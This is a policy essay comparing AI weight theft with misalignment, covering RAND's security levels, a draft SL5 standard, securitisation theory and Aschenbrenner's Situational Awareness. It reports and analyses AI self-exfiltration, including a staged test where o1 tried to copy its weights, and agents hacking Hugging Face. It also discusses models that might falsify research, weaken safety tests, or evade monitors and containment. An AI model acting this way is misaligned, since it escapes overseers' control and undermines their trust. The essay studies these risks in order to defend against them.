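# Weight theft, espionage and misalignment in AI security policy

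## What weight theft and misalignment are, and how one could displace the other

Since about 2024, people who make policy on advanced AI have increasingly worried that a rival state, usually China, will copy the most capable models or learn the techniques behind them. An older worry is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned model could do great harm without being stolen, while still held by the company that built it. People who care about both problems disagree about how they interact. Some think that securing models against theft is a large part of keeping a dangerous model contained. Others think that foreign thieves are so easy to rally against that governments and companies will direct at them the effort that misalignment needed.

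### Weights and algorithmic insights

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that combines them with what the user types in. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights, using a vast body of text and other data, to improve the model's output. The final values hold what the model has learned. A model may have anywhere from tens of millions to trillions of weights, according to the trade outlet SecurityWeek.

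The file is worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the cost of training GPT-4 would buy about 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is a smaller secret than the weights and harder to guard, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

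A copied file matches the original bit for bit, so the thief's model can do whatever the developer's model can do. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. The copied file doesn't include most of the developer's safeguards, such as request filters, logs and staff who can close an account. The thief can also train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Nobody can take back a leaked file. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

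Algorithmic insights, or algorithmic secrets, are the know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the report on weights, includes in the term new model designs, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more efficiently. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

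Stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, while a stolen insight lets a thief who also has the chips, data and engineers build capability over several generations of models. Insights are also harder to guard, because a good idea may fit in a sentence and slip out in conversation, whereas terabytes of weights can stay on a few secured servers.

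The RAND team use reinforcement learning from human feedback as an illustration. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and those judgements then steer its training. The team write that an adversary who stole the method before publication could have improved the usability and alignment of every language model it trained. They present this as an advantage lost to the other side, which it would have been. But it also means that some algorithmic secrets are alignment methods, and anyone who fears misaligned models wherever they are built should want rivals to have those.

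### Misalignment needs no thief

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so its tendencies can differ from the ones they wanted. Security does not change those tendencies, and even perfect security only ensures that no one but the developer holds the model. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made this point in terms a hawk could accept in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024). It wrote that theft erodes the American lead, but that a country that prevents all theft still has to work out how to make its AI "loyally pursue our goals".

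The developer then puts the model to work. The same group's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) names electricity grids, financial markets and the battlefield as places where a malfunction could be devastating. The most severe outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. A milder incident, which involved no theft, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who works on loss-of-control risks at the research group METR and helped investigate the break-in, discusses it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

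Theft and misalignment overlap in self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. In *OpenAI o1 system card*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an account of a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 came across memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, it tried to copy out what looked like its weights. This is evidence that a model may make the attempt, but because the test was staged, it doesn't show whether any model could get past real defences.

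### Why guarding the weights might help

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model deceives people. It restricts the model, monitors it closely and keeps it away from anything important. These precautions protect the world only while the developer has the only copy. A thief would have the same deceptive model without the monitoring, and might not know that it is deceptive. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a call for people to work on the security of AI infrastructure, lists a version of this among the disasters to avoid, in which a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, runs it without adequate controls, and ends up with a superintelligence it cannot control. The list also includes self-exfiltration as another way a model could get out.

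Theft also leaves a developer less time for safety work, which is slow. A developer that is well ahead can pause to do it, but one whose rival has just copied its best model probably feels that it cannot. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) relies heavily on this argument, which has some theoretical support. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), formal modelling of technology races points to particular danger when the competitors are closely matched.

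RAND's researchers observe that moving terabytes is comparatively easy to detect, and that most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. A cap on the data leaving a server limits a transfer whether a thief or the model started it. This is plausible but not settled. Unlike an outside hacker, a model already runs on the developer's machines, often with permission to write and execute code there. *Securing AI from exfiltration* suggests a project to map how a model might escape under SL3 and SL4 controls, the third and fourth of RAND's five levels of protection.

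Protecting weights can reduce other risks even when the motive is national rivalry. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) imagine the United States ordering its AI companies to protect their weights purely to stop China from copying them. The order could still keep dangerous models from terrorists and make a runaway acceleration of AI less likely. They compare this with the United States giving up its biological weapons programme, which it did to keep the technology from its adversaries. The whole world ended up at lower risk as a result.

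### Why it might crowd misalignment out

Ministers have limited time and agencies have limited staff, so they can attend to only a few problems at once. A rival state with a record of hacking is much easier to explain to a minister than an unwanted tendency somewhere in a model's weights. The Center for AI Policy saw attention shift this way when the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center distinguished safety, which concerns things that may be faulty in themselves, from security, which concerns attack. It read the institute's new remit as covering only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to worrying about the pilot and ignoring the aeroplane.

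The natural response to a rival is also to go faster and disclose less. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Going faster leaves less time for testing. Secrecy hampers alignment research, which improves when outsiders can check it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that the strictest protection of insights would restrict researchers' travel and communication. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, grants that an us-versus-them story wins government support, but thinks that it gives China a reason to join a risky race.

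Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further and argue that talk of an arms race has helped speed up military adoption of AI while lowering safety thresholds. But they also blame talk of "speculative" existential risks, so shifting attention from Chinese spies to rogue superintelligence would not satisfy them.

Concern about weight theft can also draw attention to misalignment, because an official who starts out worrying about stolen weights has to learn what the models can do and may come to worry about the models themselves. Guarding the weights can also give the leader in AI development time to work on safety, but this benefit depends on the leader using its lead for safety rather than to get further ahead. Even then, the race modelling described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* suggests that safety work can raise the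 overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Securitisation

Securitisation theory, from international relations, describes how one danger comes to take priority over others. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise it, securitisation typically requires that people see a threat to the survival of something, feel that it cannot wait, and are willing to break the normal rules to meet it. A political actor declares that something precious, usually the nation, may not survive. If the audience accepts this, measures that it would normally refuse become acceptable. If the audience doesn't accept it, the actor has made only a "securitising move", as E-IR's textbook introduction *Securitisation Theory* calls it.

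A government can securitise weight theft even if Chinese spies really are after the weights, so the theory does not imply that the threat is invented. It is not entirely clear how much rule-breaking the definition requires. In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, Floyd (2016) shows that the three authors treat emergency action as essential in one place but accept a well-argued existential threat as enough in another. She proposes a more practical test, which is met when somebody declares a threat and somebody acts, with the declared threat as the justification. That test suits AI policy better, because much of that policy consists of technical standards and company promises that break no rules.

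Securitisation matters for displacement because it ranks issues. According to E-IR, the typical claim is that "if we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". Misalignment can easily be among the issues pushed aside, but it can also be the problem put first. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, made the same kind of claim on behalf of humanity in 2023, when it declared that the risk of extinction from AI belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts and found that they differed sharply in the threats they emphasised. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.67% of the coded passages in that report and regulation 3.34%, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in President Biden's executive order of 2023. They also cite the political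 scientist Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that when a national security framing prevails over one centred on humanity, great powers put their own strength before humanity's survival.

### Three tests of displacement

Displacement here means that the focus on theft and rivals takes attention, resources or time away from misalignment work. Tests of attention, remedy and pace can help detect it.

An institution's attention can be measured by which risk it names, staffs and funds. The case for displacement is stronger if theft replaces misalignment in its mission statement, and much stronger if people and money move too. The case is weaker if both efforts grow, or if the old team continues its work under a new name. It also matters whose time is measured. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model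 weights* that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights. This is not a sign of displacement, because a head of information security would not otherwise have spent that time on alignment research.

The test of remedy is to suppose that a model is misaligned and that nobody is trying to steal it, and then consider what a security measure would still do. Limits on outgoing data would still hinder self-exfiltration. Screening staff for foreign ties would do almost nothing, and a secrecy rule that shut out independent testers would make matters worse. Failing this test does not prove displacement, because a measure can be worth having against theft even if it does nothing about misalignment. Displacement occurs when an institution adopts such a measure instead of one that addresses misalignment, or cites it when asked about misalignment.

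Pace concerns whether a measure leaves more or less time for safety work before models become dangerous. If a government cites a rival as its reason for skipping tests or rushing deployment, that is evidence of displacement. A developer's decision to hold back a model until its defences are ready is evidence against displacement, at least if the developer uses the delay to study the model. A longer lead is hard to assess because its benefit depends on what people later do with the extra time. That time should count only to the extent that somebody uses it for safety work, or has at least made a binding commitment to do so.

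If attention to misalignment falls while attention to theft rises, the rise may not have caused the fall. A change of government could cause both. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed that the threat-minded documents they studied came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-minded ones from Joe Biden's. They call the pattern inconclusive, though, and an order that Trump signed in 2020 does not fit it well. Another explanation, from the Center for AI Policy, is that some people had come to think "AI safety" included emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. That would give politicians a reason to avoid the phrase even if no models had been stolen. Attempts at theft may also have become more common.

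Better evidence would be a decision that trades one problem against the other, such as a budget that cuts alignment research explicitly to fund counter-espionage. The evidence is stronger if alarm about theft came before the cut, under the same government. Comparing institutions also helps. If attention to misalignment faded just as fast at an institution that never took much interest in theft, concern about theft probably didn't cause the decline.

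## RAND's security levels for model weights and algorithmic insights

Security for AI models is usually measured on the five-level scale (SL1 to SL5) in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors (2024). Several developers have since drawn on it in their safety frameworks. Two documents from 2026 extend the scale, one to algorithmic insights and the other to the detailed engineering of SL5. These documents mostly address theft, especially by states. Their measures are therefore a good case for applying the test of remedy, by asking what they would do about a misaligned model that nobody is trying to steal.

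### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From these interviews and published cases, it listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if somebody had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The vectors range from unpatched software and carelessly exposed passwords to wiretaps, bribery, armed break-ins and a military takeover of the site.

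*Securing AI Model Weights* describes five classes of attacker by headcount, time and money, and defines each security level as the protection needed to stop the matching class.

| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget | Some of the safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
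| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Insider-threat programme, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted during use |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

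SL3 covers both insiders and criminal gangs because they take about the same effort to stop, although an insider has much less money and much more access. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The definitions are worded more cautiously at the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces.

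### A bribed engineer at each level

The experts scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an ordinary technology company with basic protection. A score of 1 means that a single attempt has at most a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the thief nearer to the weights, since a real theft would usually combine several vectors. RAND generally introduces a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters.

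RAND scores bribery, for example, at 1 for amateurs and opportunists, 4 for criminals and insiders, 4 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. SL1 and SL2 therefore include little meant to stop it. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2, because that level doesn't plan for them. An engineer who takes a bribe at SL2 will leave a trail in the logs but may well succeed in stealing the weights.

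At SL3, the company gives fewer people access to the weights. They work through software that makes copying difficult, and some sensitive steps need more than one person's approval. To steal the weights, the engineer now needs an accomplice or a flaw in the software. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and hardware limits on how fast data can leave, so the engineer could not send the weights out quickly even with permission to use them. At SL5, nobody handles the weights unsupervised, and the rules on data transfer should stop even an approved person from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Security at this level hardly depends on the engineer's honesty, so it is useful when the insider is an AI model.

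The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but much less about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights are secure only if the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and cheap, while others thought these limits would not stop a thief and would severely hamper legitimate use.

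### Guarding ideas as well as files

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and 38 attack vectors, and added six more vectors, mostly because people can pass on an idea without copying a file. The new vectors include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of a researcher in conversation, and approaching former employees. Their experts worried most about human intelligence (spying through people) and about staff letting something slip at a conference or party.

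The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the levels for weights. They are organised around compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person knows only a part. At ISL2, staff tell colleagues only what they need to know, as an informal habit. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, each with a codeword, an access list and its own non-disclosure agreement. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments apart, so that even a privileged user in one cannot read files in another. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

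RAND describes ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice and compares ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 changes employees' lives a great deal. They submit publications for review, follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships and go through exit screening when they leave a secure workspace. ISL5 rules out remote work on protected insights and may include living quarters on site. RAND acknowledges that confining people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI, where a researcher often needs to combine ideas from several areas. Experts generally agreed that security was needed and that such measures were burdensome, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified the burden.

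### A standard for SL5

RAND's benchmarks list security measures but don't explain how to implement them. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for that level. It supplements the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, so that a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to add.

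Under the draft, a lab develops its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to any outside network. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the models that need the most protection. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The rooms follow American rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices, no windows unless safety codes require them, and paired doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in.

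Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that a lab must start years before it needs them. Secure buildings and staff vetting systems take a long time to set up. SL5 also needs AI processors that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or physically tampers with the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. New features take years to reach a finished chip, so a lab has to press for them during the design stage. Other requirements depend on further research. For example, nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned, so the draft tells labs to isolate and screen incoming data while they invest in better methods.

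RAND expected that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues particularly doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough to guard against a top state, and they raise the possibility of classified contracts, intelligence sharing or new legal powers. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. A national effort would bring officials into the labs, where they might learn more about the models. But they would be brought in for their knowledge of espionage and building security, and somebody would have to give them a reason to look at how the models behave.

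### Where the labs stand, and whether SL5 would be enough

RAND did not grade individual companies, so these estimates are rough. In 2024, RAND listed urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully put in place, including gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems (part of SL2) and insider-threat programmes (part of SL3). This suggests that the developers as a group fell short of a complete SL3 at the time. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the lower-level measures. SL5 is much further off. RAND called it impossible in 2024 and guessed that some critical measures might take five years to develop, which agrees with the Task Force's target.

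Specialists disagree about whether any organisation can keep out a determined state. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND's scores give some support to the second view. RAND scores a top-priority operation's chance of getting digital access to a network with no outside connection at 4, or 60–80%, and such a network is central to SL5.

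This is why the higher levels require several independent layers. Suppose, for illustration, that such an attacker has a 70% chance of getting past any one layer. It would get past the two layers of SL3 about half the time, the four of SL4 about 24% of the time, and the eight of SL5 about 6% of the time. Real layers are less independent than this, since one corrupt administrator may be able to open several. A state that fails can also try again. SL5 would probably make theft much slower and more expensive, but a policy that works only if the weights never leak assumes more protection than RAND's levels offer.

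### Why espionage is easier to grasp

Security institutions took up weight theft readily because it resembles work they already do. They start with an opponent whose resources they can estimate, and RAND's table lists the opponent's headcount and budget. A similar estimate is partly possible for misaligned models. Evaluators can measure how well a model hacks, and could in principle place it on RAND's scale by estimating how many professionals would be needed to do the same job, and for how long. This comparison is realistic now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. But any such rating would go out of date with the next model, and it would cover only ability. Planners can assume that spies intend to do harm, whereas a model's intentions are harder to establish than its abilities.

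Weights are also stored in specific places, which can be physically guarded. A model's unwanted tendencies are encoded in the same weights as its useful abilities, so nobody can physically separate them. I don't think the lack of a separate location is decisive, however.

 

Algorithmic insights are scattered across code, conversations and people's heads, and RAND still managed to write five levels of protection for them.

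A company can also simulate a theft. Outside reviewers test its defences from SL2 upwards, an elite team with access to the system's design attacks it at SL3, and staff repeatedly try to get the weights out at SL4. The counterpart for misalignment is a staged test of the model's behaviour, such as the 2024 self-exfiltration test of OpenAI's o1. A model may recognise such a test and behave well until it is over, a problem that doesn't arise when testing security barriers. A company can partly avoid this problem by ordering the model to escape and checking whether the barriers hold. This works whatever the model's aims are, provided it tries its best, and would fit easily into the SL4 exercises, but it would not reveal whether the model sabotages its ordinary work.

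Precedents help to persuade officials, and cybersecurity has plenty. RAND cites WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which cost its victims more than $10 billion. The Hugging Face break-in is a precedent for AI agents that attack an outside company, but the o1 evidence of self-exfiltration comes from a staged test. RAND could still have put self-exfiltration on its list, because its rules allowed threats that were new but likely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had a label for "misaligned AI exfiltration" when they analysed the discussions at their May 2025 workshop, but none of their 44 vectors has that name. The nearest are coding assistants that leak restricted information and models that an attacker has poisoned to smuggle secrets out. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI safety, compared with four in security engineering and three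 in human intelligence, which may help explain the omission.

Finally, countering espionage is already an established responsibility with established rules. Thiergart and colleagues could copy whole controls from NIST's catalogue and take their building rules from the American intelligence agencies. Misalignment has no comparable body of rules, and the government AI institutes that might take responsibility for it are only a few years old. Inside a company, the closest fit is the team that handles insider threats. Thiergart and colleagues encourage giving the problem to that team by describing models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". Treating misalignment this way gives it a department and a budget, but insider-threat teams rely heavily on background checks, personnel records and contracts, which are of little use with a model.

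### The same measures against a misaligned model

Thiergart and colleagues believe that defences against states and against misaligned models "substantially overlap". Their first version contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though they say later versions will probably deal with the threat more directly.

Some defenses against weight theft also work against self-exfiltration, in which a misaligned model copies out its own weights. The limit on outgoing data works as well against the model as against a bribed engineer. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave, which gives the staff time to notice. Requiring signed software keeps the model from running its own programs next to the weights. Chips that decrypt the weights only internally would keep the file unreadable even if the model took over the host computer. Two people, including a specially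 cleared custodian, must approve operations on the weights, so the model would have to deceive or recruit both.

Current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a forbidden one, and a model that writes code for those chips might be good at finding such combinations. The strongest protections assume an isolated network, but a model that serves customers or browses the web has to work outside one. Such a model can also do harm through the tools it uses, even if its weights stay in place.

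Many other measures would do almost nothing to stop a model from stealing its own weights. Radio shielding, masking noise at the windows, travel restrictions and exit searches are meant to stop people or block eavesdropping. Staff vetting might help a little if a model tried to persuade an employee to carry the weights out.

The larger problem is a misaligned model that stays inside and does the work it has permission to do. Thiergart and colleagues describe protecting a lab that is approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5. In their design, models write and run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, where code can run without full human review so that research stays fast. A misaligned model could falsify a result there, weaken a safety test or skew the plans for its successor, without sending anything past the perimeter. Confinement limits which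 machines the model can reach but doesn't ensure that its results are accurate. Screening incoming data helps little, because it concentrates on material from outside. Catching this sabotage requires people who check the research itself and study the model's behaviour.

Planning only for theft could also affect containment for years. According to the draft, the building rules a lab needs depend on whether it prioritizes the theft of weights and keys or also plans for sabotage, stolen insights and "autonomy threats", which presumably means AI systems that act on their own. Secure buildings take years to complete, so a lab that plans only for theft now may find in 2029 that its facility is unsuitable for a model it cannot trust.

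### What secrecy costs safety research

Some safety research requires access to the model weights. Under the SL5 draft, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model functions from its internal computations, would take place inside the enclaves. Researchers there could not use interactive coding tools, and every program would need to be tested and signed before it ran. These rules would slow interpretability work, which is exploratory and may involve changing the code many times in a day. Experiments that don't touch the protected weights, including safety research on smaller models, could proceed quickly outside the enclaves, but researchers who need to look inside the most dangerous model would work under the slowest conditions.

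Compartmentalisation makes it harder to understand a model as a whole. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users may need to examine its training data, the behaviour its developers rewarded and the changes they made afterwards. At ISL3 and above, this information could be in separate compartments, and at ISL5 no one may belong to two of the most sensitive ones. This affects the company's own safety team as well as outside evaluators. RAND's SL3 does give an external team access to the system's design and code so that it can test the defences. A company would have to make a similar arrangement for people who test the model.

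Compartments do have one advantage against misalignment, because barriers that stop privileged human users could also restrict what a misaligned model knows. An AI assistant that works across all of a company's code can learn a lot about the company, including how its defences work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already worry that such assistants will reveal restricted material to the wrong employees.

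Whistleblowers are in a more awkward position. ISL2 includes protected ways for staff to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)", but an employee who believes that a model is deceiving its developers has a different sort of concern. At the higher levels, the company reviews what staff publish and say to the media, and monitors them for signs of disloyalty. It may also plant false details in documents to trace leaks. These methods would expose an employee who had warned a regulator as readily as they would expose a spy. Because information is compartmentalised, the employee may also know only some of the facts, which makes a warning easier to dismiss. A company should exempt safety disclosures to regulators before it adopts the other measures.

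Whether a company shares its alignment methods depends on what it decides to classify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve protection, so a developer could follow their advice and still publish its safety research. But methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback make models both better behaved and more useful, and a reviewer whose job is to prevent leaks has little reason to release such doubtful cases. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes prioritising leak prevention over other organisational goals.

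A developer can avoid much of this burden because the two scales are separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that an organisation might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. This combination would appeal to someone mainly worried about misalignment, because it keeps the data limits and isolated storage that help to contain a model while requiring little more than ordinary discretion about research. It would not satisfy someone who mainly fears that a rival will catch up by stealing insights. The amount of secrecy a developer imposes on its research, beyond what it needs to guard the weights, is therefore some indication of whether it worries more about misalignment or about rivals.

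## Situational Awareness: the case for locking down the labs and keeping the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants AI labs to keep far more secrets, both to stop China from catching up and to leave time for alignment. He spent a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. The argument runs roughly as follows:

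1. Around 2027, in his most likely scenario, AI companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can then do AI research itself. Progress speeds up so much that superintelligence may follow in under a year. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion.
2. The first country with superintelligence has a decisive military advantage.
3. China can compete, by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.
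4. American labs cannot currently stop that theft.
5. Nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, but researchers can probably work it out if they have time.
6. They will have time only if the United States and its allies are well ahead.

*Situational Awareness* concludes that the United States should lock down its AI labs immediately, keep its lead, and eventually turn the work into a government project.

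Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Axios's 2024 summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted that Aschenbrenner had founded an AGI investment firm, so he may profit if people believe him. The date matters more to some parts of his argument than to others. Secure data centres take years to build, so a later arrival of AGI would give the labs a better chance of finishing them. But it would greatly weaken the case for taking risks now to beat China.

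### What a thief would gain

In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that the leading labs guard their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up does. He thinks Google DeepMind may be the most secure of them, but the company rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, where level 4 gives some chance of stopping a top state. He also cites the indictment of Ding, a Google employee accused of stealing AI code for use in China. Ding allegedly pasted the code into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account.

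Aschenbrenner worries about China stealing the weights of a model that can do AI research. If it did so just before an intelligence explosion, it could run many copies of the model and start an intelligence explosion of its own, even if it had been far behind until then. The United States would lose its lead just when it most needed time to check that its own systems were safe. He didn't think the weights of 2024 models were worth much to China.

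He argues that algorithmic secrets need protection sooner, because the labs are already working out the methods that will lead to AGI. He expects American labs to be years ahead on algorithms by default, a lead that could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he guesses that American export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can hardly check this prediction, because a leaked idea leaves less trace than a copied file and Chinese researchers may reach some of the same ideas on their own.

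Aschenbrenner defers to RAND's report on weights for remedies, and his own list is close to its SL5. He wants the same protection for the computers that run finished models, because automated researchers would run on them and thieves could steal the weights from them too. A security specialist told him that even after a crash effort by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance below 10% would take something like a government project.

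Aschenbrenner's historical model is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements which suggested that graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed it. The story is a good argument for hiding results that only help an enemy build a weapon, but a weaker one for hiding alignment methods, since publishing those would make a rival's models safer too.

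### Where misalignment ranks

In *Superalignment*, the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, a human rater could not tell whether the code contained a back door, so training could not discourage one. He adds that a model trained by trial and error to make money running a business may well learn to lie, commit fraud and seek power, because these can be profitable.

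He expects researchers to muddle through, first aligning models that are only somewhat more capable than people. Once they trusted those models, they would use millions of copies to work out how to align the next ones. He thinks several methods could help with the first stage. AI assistants could point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code. Training a model to be honest about easy questions might also make it honest about hard ones. His own team at OpenAI tested a version of this by having a small model supervise a larger one, which closed part of the gap in ability. Other researchers were trying to build a kind of lie detector from a model's internal computations.

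He gives this plan "a pretty reasonable shot" of mostly working for the first stage. The intelligence explosion frightens him more. During it, model failures could go from embarrassing to catastrophic within a year. By then the models probably wouldn't reason in readable English, and people would rely on automated AI researchers, which might not be honest, to tell them whether alignment was going well.

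Even so, he writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". In a footnote, he says he worries most about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unforeseen dangers. He adds that superintelligence might let authoritarians rule for billions of years.

Aschenbrenner ranks misalignment below war but still wants much more work on it. He complains that perhaps only a few dozen serious researchers are working on the problem, and says labs should be willing to commit a large fraction of their computing power to alignment during the intelligence explosion. But he thinks security is more urgent. In the security chapter, he claims that almost nothing else people do on national competition or AI safety will matter unless they fix security soon.

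Much of the security Aschenbrenner wants would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, and he recommends it partly for that reason. He also proposes measures specifically against misalignment, which the first draft of the SL5 standard lacks. Weaker but trusted models would monitor the stronger ones, possibly with as much computing power as those models use. Developers would keep biology and chemistry out of the training data and put off the riskiest training methods for as long as possible. He concedes that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any of these defences, so he values them mainly for the margin of error they provide.

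### Turning a lead into time for alignment

Aschenbrenner links theft to alignment because theft would shorten the United States' lead over China, leaving less time for safety work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he thinks that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through its intelligence explosion for fear that China would finish first. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead by stopping for six months in the middle, or by moving much of its computing power from making models more capable to making them safe.

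Some invented numbers illustrate how security helps. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead and has a 50% chance of losing its whole lead to theft. Its expected lead is then 0.5 × 6 = 3 months. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 months. The average understates the benefit if safety work needs one long stretch. A fix that takes four months is possible only if the lead survives, and the chance of that rises from 50% to 90%.

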